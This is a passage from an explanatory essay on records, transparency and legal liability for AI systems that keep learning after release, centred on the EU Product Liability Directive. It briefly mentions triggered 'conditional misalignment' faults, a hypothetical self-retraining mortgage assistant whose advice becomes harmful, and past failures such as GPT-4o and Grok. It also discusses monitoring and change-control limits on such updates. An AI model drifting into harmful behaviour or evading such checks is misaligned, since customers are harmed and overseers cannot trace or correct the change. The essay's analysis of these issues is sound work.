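Automatic changes can be harder to notice than human ones. When Ollama converted two model files during the Tantular Cyber tests, one of the new files was identical to Tantular's own weights. Part of the supposed comparison between two models therefore compared Tantular with itself, so the scores matched.

The original report still named the old files, and Ghifiardi and Rachman now treat the affected results as exploratory. They took responsibility for the error by publishing it, though no individual had decided to make the change. Nobody was harmed, and the change came from a file conversion in a laboratory test, not from a model altering itself, but the weights did change without the record being updated.

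### How much outsiders can see

OpenAI and xAI chose to explain their failures, and outsiders usually depend on companies making that choice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much the developers of major AI models disclose. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the index's December 2025 edition as current.

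*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on their main model. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores, and this raised the average by nearly ten points.

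The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last place with 14. Scores varied considerably in the areas closest to an update record.

| Area | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 12 | 31% |
| The data's size, contents and availability | 5 | 15% |
| Basic facts about the model, including models it came from | 4 | 38% |
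| Release, including versions and change logs | 8 | 69% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% |

All 13 companies published a change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) had no published protocol for naming and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues note that those companies' customers may struggle to understand what changed or confirm they are using the right version. An outsider is therefore more likely to learn that a model changed than what data changed it. The indicators on training data include the main sources of user data and how users learn that the company trains on it, which would matter most for a system that learns from its customers. OpenAI satisfied one of the 12 indicators on acquiring data, and xAI satisfied none.

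The Index gives a point for having a change log, whether or not the log is informative. OpenAI received the point in the year it admitted that its notes on the GPT-4o update had been inadequate, though the Index scored a different OpenAI model. None of the 100 indicators covers who approved a particular update or why. The closest covers whether some body reviews core issues before a model's release. A company could therefore get a perfect score even if an injured customer could not identify the person who approved the update.

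The Index also measures only what companies publish. A company with a low score might keep excellent internal records and produce them for a court. The score is therefore much more relevant to whether the press, researchers and customers can begin to ask questions than to what an official investigation could establish.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the comparison is unreliable because only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. There are clearer signs that companies became less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies agreeing to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but did not in 2025. IBM's score suggests that the others could disclose more, although IBM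 sells to businesses and so has more reason to disclose than a company that sells chatbots to the public.

### Why public incidents cannot give a success rate

The failures of Tay, GPT-4o and Grok are famous because they were easy to recognise in a screenshot. An unsuitable mortgage recommendation looks like ordinary bad advice until somebody connects it with others. How quickly OpenAI and xAI noticed their problems is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a lender would notice one.

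Larger collections of incidents have a similar limitation, because their totals can rise when systems fail more often, when more people use them or when more people report problems. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Another count, by the OECD, reached 435 in one month at the start of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also warns of persistent gaps in measurement, including a lack of standardised data on explainability.

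Even a complete list of public failures would leave out the cases where records worked best. Suppose companies prepare 1,000 faulty updates, half of them at companies with good records. Those companies catch 90% of their faulty updates before release, while the others catch 50%. The public then sees 50 failures from companies with good records and 250 from the rest. Someone who studied only the 50 would find a good record behind every failure and might decide that records were useless, because they would not see the 450 faulty updates that the same companies stopped.

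The selection can also make records look better than they are. Cases with a detailed public explanation are easier to study, and a company is more likely to publish one if its records are good and not too embarrassing. A company that cannot work out what happened may issue a short apology or nothing. Famous incidents can therefore show what one company was able to establish, but not how often others could do the same.

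Estimating that would require a count of all updates, including those that reviewers rejected and those that engineers quietly reversed, and an independent way to find harmful updates that nobody noticed. Companies hold most of this information. Cursor, for example, could report how many of its five-hourly checkpoints it held back, what made its staff suspicious, and how many it had to withdraw after release.

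## How the law assigns responsibility for behaviour after release

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI chose how much to disclose about their failures, but a court can order a company to hand over its records. Some laws also make a company pay for harm even if nobody there understood how its system worked. Under *strict liability*, an injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless, so she can win a case where Matthias would say it is unjust to blame anyone.

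The main European example is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the EU's product liability rules from 1985. It takes effect through each member state's own laws and covers products that a business first supplies or puts into use after 8 December 2026. (The original date was 9 December, which many legal summaries still give, but a correction in May 2026 moved it by one day.) The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market. According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the two sets of rules will probably operate side by side for about ten years.

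### What an injured person must prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. Products now include software. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software covers cloud services as well as installed programs, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. Open-source software that people develop and share outside any business is exempt.

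A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to show that the defect caused her injury, but she doesn't have to trace the defect to the training data. The investigation of the mortgage assistant was difficult largely because nobody could tell which of the 200 question-and-answer pairs from night 41 had changed it, or how. A product claim can succeed without that information.

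These rules fit Ferrario and Hatherley's hypothetical stroke system better than the mortgage assistant, because the stroke system can cause physical injury. The patient who deteriorated after the junior doctor missed the update could argue that the lack of a usable warning made the system defective, since courts must consider a product's instructions and presentation. The provider could not limit its liability by blaming the doctor, because a third party's mistake does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person.

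Showing that the system stayed within its approved limits would not be enough to protect the provider. The directive exempts a manufacturer if obeying the law caused the defect, which is much narrower than exempting any manufacturer that obeyed the law. The patient would still have to persuade the court that people are entitled to expect such a warning and that its absence led to the injury.

Stored versions would be useful evidence, but a difference between them would not be enough to prove a defect. Under the directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one came before or after it. If an old version of the stroke system gave safer advice than the new one, the patient would know what had changed, but she would still have to show that the new version was less safe than people could expect. The same rule protects a manufacturer that fixes its system after an accident, because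 the improved version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

### Defects that appear after release

Matthias's lift manufacturer argued that the lift had changed its own settings since installation. The directive keeps a version of this defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. But the manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from software within its control, including updates, or if it could have supplied an update necessary for safety and did not.

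The European Union defines a manufacturer's control broadly. It covers changes the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it authorises or consents to. A manufacturer also has control if it is able to supply updates. A company can therefore have legal control over an update that nobody there has read or understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require much more than this for meaningful human control.

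The definition refers to the actions of manufacturers and third parties, and a system that retrains itself is neither. That probably makes little difference for a product like the mortgage assistant. The lender runs the training script and can replace the assistant on any night, so it would struggle to argue that the updates were outside its control. A company that sold a self-updating program and then lost all access to the copies on customers' computers would have a better argument.

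When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) concludes that manufacturers may be liable for defects that arise from an AI system's continuous learning while the system remains under their control. On that reading, learning after release does not create a gap in legal liability, though it may still create one in moral responsibility.

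Another defence, which could matter more for AI, exempts manufacturers who prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Because the standard is objective, a company cannot rely on its own engineers' ignorance. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, not whether they could have explained it, so update opacity would not be enough. If a few hundred test questions would have shown that an update had made a medical adviser dangerous, the defect was discoverable even if no expert could have said what had happened inside the model.

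A harder case would be a fault that appears only when a question resembles some obscure part of the training data, as in the experiments on conditional misalignment. A manufacturer might argue that no reasonable set of tests would have included a question that triggers the fault. This argument weakens as researchers publish more about such faults. What is known while the manufacturer still controls the product also counts, so a company that keeps updating a system may not be able to rely on what scientists knew at launch.

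A company could use an update record to show that it had run every test then known for that kind of fault, while a claimant could use the record to show that the company knew of a suitable test and did not run it.

Member states may depart from this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. A company could therefore have to compensate a customer in Finland for a defect that nobody could have discovered, but owe nothing under these rules to a customer in Germany with the same injury.

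### When a company must open its records

A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at the claimant's request if she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible. The order can cover only evidence that the company holds, and only as far as disclosure is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. This requirement would help if a company tried to answer a simple question with thousands of training examples.

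If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company may try to rebut the presumption, but it would have to do so without the evidence it withheld, or explain why it is now willing to produce it.

Germany's new product liability law goes further than the directive requires, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). The law, published on 27 October 2026, also allows courts to order disclosure from third parties, including software suppliers. This could matter a great deal for AI products, because the company that sells one may know very little about the data behind the model it bought. A court could ask the supplier directly about the model's lineage.

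The supplier could still refuse to reveal its trade secrets. Refusing would not create a presumption that the product was defective, but the supplier might face penalties if it refused without good grounds. The German law also lets an independent expert assess whether material such as source code or training data needs to stay confidential, so that it can be examined without going straight to the other side.

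The presumption is less helpful if a company never kept records. The duty to disclose covers evidence the company has, and a court might not treat a missing log as a refusal to disclose it. A&O Shearman notes that German courts can make a company create a document by compiling information it already holds, but this can't produce test results for a version that was never tested.

Under European Union law, courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. Someone injured by a system that has since changed a hundred times would have a good case for excessive difficulty if the old versions no longer exist. She would still need some evidence that a defect was likely, such as a screenshot of the advice or similar complaints from other customers.

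The level of difficulty required may depend on where she lives. According to Reed Smith, the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding language, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

A court also presumes that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, so a missing log might sometimes help her establish this presumption. She would have to show that the logging rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm, which may be hard for a rule about record-keeping.

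Even a company with excellent records may prefer to withhold them. Suppose a claimant wants €50,000, and the company's log would help 300 other customers prove similar claims. Disclosing the log could cost the company €15 million, so it might do better to accept the presumption, lose the case and pay the claimant. She would get her money, but no one outside the company would find out what had happened. In Bovens's terms, the company would have faced consequences without giving a proper account.

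### How long the evidence has to last

The time limits for claims are long compared with the life of one version of a self-updating system. A claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be liable. An outer limit of ten years also applies, and Eversheds Sutherland says it rises to 25 for physical injuries that are slow to appear.

A system that updates every night goes through about 3,650 versions in ten years. At seven billion weights per version and two bytes per weight, storing them all would take roughly 51 terabytes, which a bank or a medical software company could easily afford. The customers' conversations are a bigger problem. If a company deletes them to protect privacy and a claim arrives in the third year, the company may have the right version of the model but no record of what the customer asked it.

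Good records can also protect the company. It may rebut every presumption, so it could use the stored version to show that the advice was sound or that the faulty advice came from a different system. If it had kept only the latest weights, it would have to defend a version it no longer had.

### Who counts as the manufacturer after a change

The problem of many hands is smaller for the claimant than for someone trying to divide blame fairly. If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can recover the full amount from any one of them without working out their shares. That company can then try to recover money from the others. No contract with the manufacturer can remove her rights.

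If an injured person cannot identify a responsible company in the European Union, they can ask the distributor that supplied the product to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable itself. This gives distributors a strong reason to know where their products came from, even if they don't know how the products work.

The question of who made a product is more difficult when somebody modifies it after release. A person or company becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. A modification is substantial if product safety rules say so. Where those rules set no threshold, it must meet both of these conditions:

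- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

These conditions make the original risk assessment important evidence. If a manufacturer foresaw that its model would learn from customers and wrote down how this might change the model's performance, the change may not count as a substantial modification. A vague prediction that performance "may evolve" should not be enough, but courts will have to decide how specific a manufacturer must be.

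Wilf-Townsend offers an example that tests these rules. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the tool for some time and unintentionally changes it until it discriminates illegally against clients. All three contributed to the result. The agent's use caused the final change, but the agent may be the least able to detect or prevent it.

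The directive would probably do little for the clients, because the damage it covers does not include being refused insurance or charged too much. Its rules still suggest who would be liable if the same chain of events produced a tool that physically injured someone.

| Party | Possible ground for liability | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | The model was a defective component | The fault came from the design of the finished tool |
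| Software company | It made the tool and can still update it | The fault was undiscoverable |
| Professional user | Her use substantially modified the tool | The company built the tool to learn this way |

The user has the strongest defence of the three if she used the tool normally. A company that sells a tool designed to learn from its users has arguably consented to the resulting changes, so they remain within the company's control. She would also count as the modified tool's manufacturer only if she supplied it to others or put it into service. Her defence is weaker if she deliberately removes a safeguard, and Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they intentionally modify a model to do something illegal.

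Even then, suing the user may not be enough. Wilf-Townsend points out that such users may be hard to find or unable to pay. That's a good reason to ask whether the developer should have made the safeguard harder to remove. He leaves open how much liability the developer should carry.

He worries more broadly that learning after release separates control over a model from expertise about it. The companies that know most about the leading models now also determine most of what those models can do. If everyday use can permanently change a model, some of that control moves to people who cannot run a proper safety test. Liability then has to fall either on users who lack the expertise or on developers who no longer fully control the model.

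The records would have to change too. If every user's copy learns separately, there may be at least as many models as users, and investigators would learn little about the copy that caused the harm from a record of the version the developer released. They would need the history of that copy. Wilf-Townsend warns that monitoring every copy continuously could raise serious privacy concerns, because it would mean watching what each user does with it. He suggests that regulators might prefer to restrict how developers let their models change instead.

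### Approving a range of changes in advance

American regulation of medical software includes an approach of this kind, the Food and Drug Administration's *Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which Ferrario and Hatherley describe, citing work from 2021. In one part of the plan, the manufacturer specifies the kinds of change it expects to make to the model. In the other, the algorithm change protocol, it sets out the methods and controls that will keep the device safe and effective when those changes are made. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in use.

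A change plan sets limits before anyone knows what the change will be, unlike an update record, which describes a change already made. The plan may suit a system that updates frequently, because a person can examine the limits carefully once instead of signing hundreds of nearly identical forms. The mortgage lender also gave a single approval before launch, but it approved a routine without limiting how that routine could change the assistant's advice.

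A proper change plan for the mortgage assistant might allow nightly training to alter how it explains interest rates and fees, but not its decisions about who can afford a loan. The algorithm change protocol could require the assistant to be tested every night on the same 1,000 affordability cases, and the previous version to be restored if it approved more than two loans that version 1 had rejected. The assistant could then change its own weights only within limits that somebody had considered and a separate program could enforce.

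The plan would still require records, because someone has to check whether the updates stayed within the limits. The 1,000 cases would also have the same gaps as any other fixed set of tests.

Under the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system can require a new assessment if they fall outside the range the provider originally assessed, while learning within that range need not. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that the Act's rules on high-risk systems that are not part of another regulated product have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

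A company that follows a change plan may still be liable for an injury under the product liability directive. The plan can be good evidence that the company took care, but liability under the directive is strict, so it doesn't depend on whether the company was careless.

### Progress in the member states

All 27 member states must put the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are likely to be late. In the second half of the summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

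Germany has since finished. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee endorsed the government's bill on 19 November, with a vote planned for 25 November, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). The law would apply from 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline. Law firms' counts differ slightly. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland still listed Lithuania among the countries that had only started, but Reed Smith gives the law's official number and the date Lithuania's parliament adopted it.

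A customer in a country that misses the deadline will presumably have to rely on older national law for a while. The directive leaves some matters to national law anyway, including how courts calculate compensation for pain and suffering.

The United Kingdom has not adopted the directive, although Northern Ireland must implement it under an agreement with the European Union. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, proposed bringing software and AI under the UK's strict liability rules. Legal 500 reports that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and that a final report is due late that year. British companies will therefore not face such a law soon unless they sell to customers in the EU.

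### Where the mortgage customer stands

Suppose the lender is German and launches its assistant in January 2027. The assistant is software that the lender developed for its own use, and the lender controls every update. The customer would probably lose a product liability claim over the bad advice on day 42, even though these facts seem to make it the sort of problem that the new law addresses.

The directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. It would not cover the customer's loss from an unaffordable mortgage, even if the lender repossessed her house, because the house would be undamaged. It also would not cover the executive whom Matthias's lift left waiting, because missing a meeting is a financial loss rather than an injury.

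She might have a claim if the debt made her ill and a doctor diagnosed a recognised condition. The directive would then cover financial losses that resulted from the illness, such as lost wages, but not the debt itself. She would also have to convince a court that unsuitable financial advice made the assistant unsafe, and the lender would surely dispute that.

Other law might still help her, because the directive doesn't affect her rights under a contract or under national rules on careless conduct. But the directive's rules on disclosure and presumed defects apply to claims for damage from defective products. A&O Shearman explains that German civil procedure otherwise recognises only specific duties to disclose evidence. The customer could therefore have less power to obtain the update record than someone injured by a faulty smart oven, even though her case might depend on it more.

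If she had to prove carelessness, the lender's decisions would matter again. She would want to see any warning the manager received before launch, the reasons for choosing the tests, and any complaints the lender ignored. Without a right to see these documents, she might know that the assistant gave her bad advice but be unable to show that anyone should have prevented it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped with this problem. It dealt with fault and causation when AI caused harm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence that claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and presumed causation under certain conditions.

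The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

Some members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026, with one Green member comparing harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That is a reasonable objection to more rules about how companies build and test their systems, but it is a weaker objection to liability rules, because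 the mortgage customer needs evidence and compensation after the system has failed.

The phone charger comparison also does little to support her case for another law. An exploding charger injures people and damages property, and the new directive already covers software that does the same. The case for another law is stronger for harms such as lost money or an unfair refusal, which the directive mostly leaves out.

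Italy has acted on its own with Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September. It gives anyone harmed by an AI system ways to obtain evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the defendant's liability insurer. Mondaq describes these tools in general terms, so it is unclear how Italian courts will apply them to purely financial losses. Even so, an Italian customer with the same mortgage and assistant might be able to obtain evidence of what happened on night 41, while the German customer might have to persuade the lender to show her.
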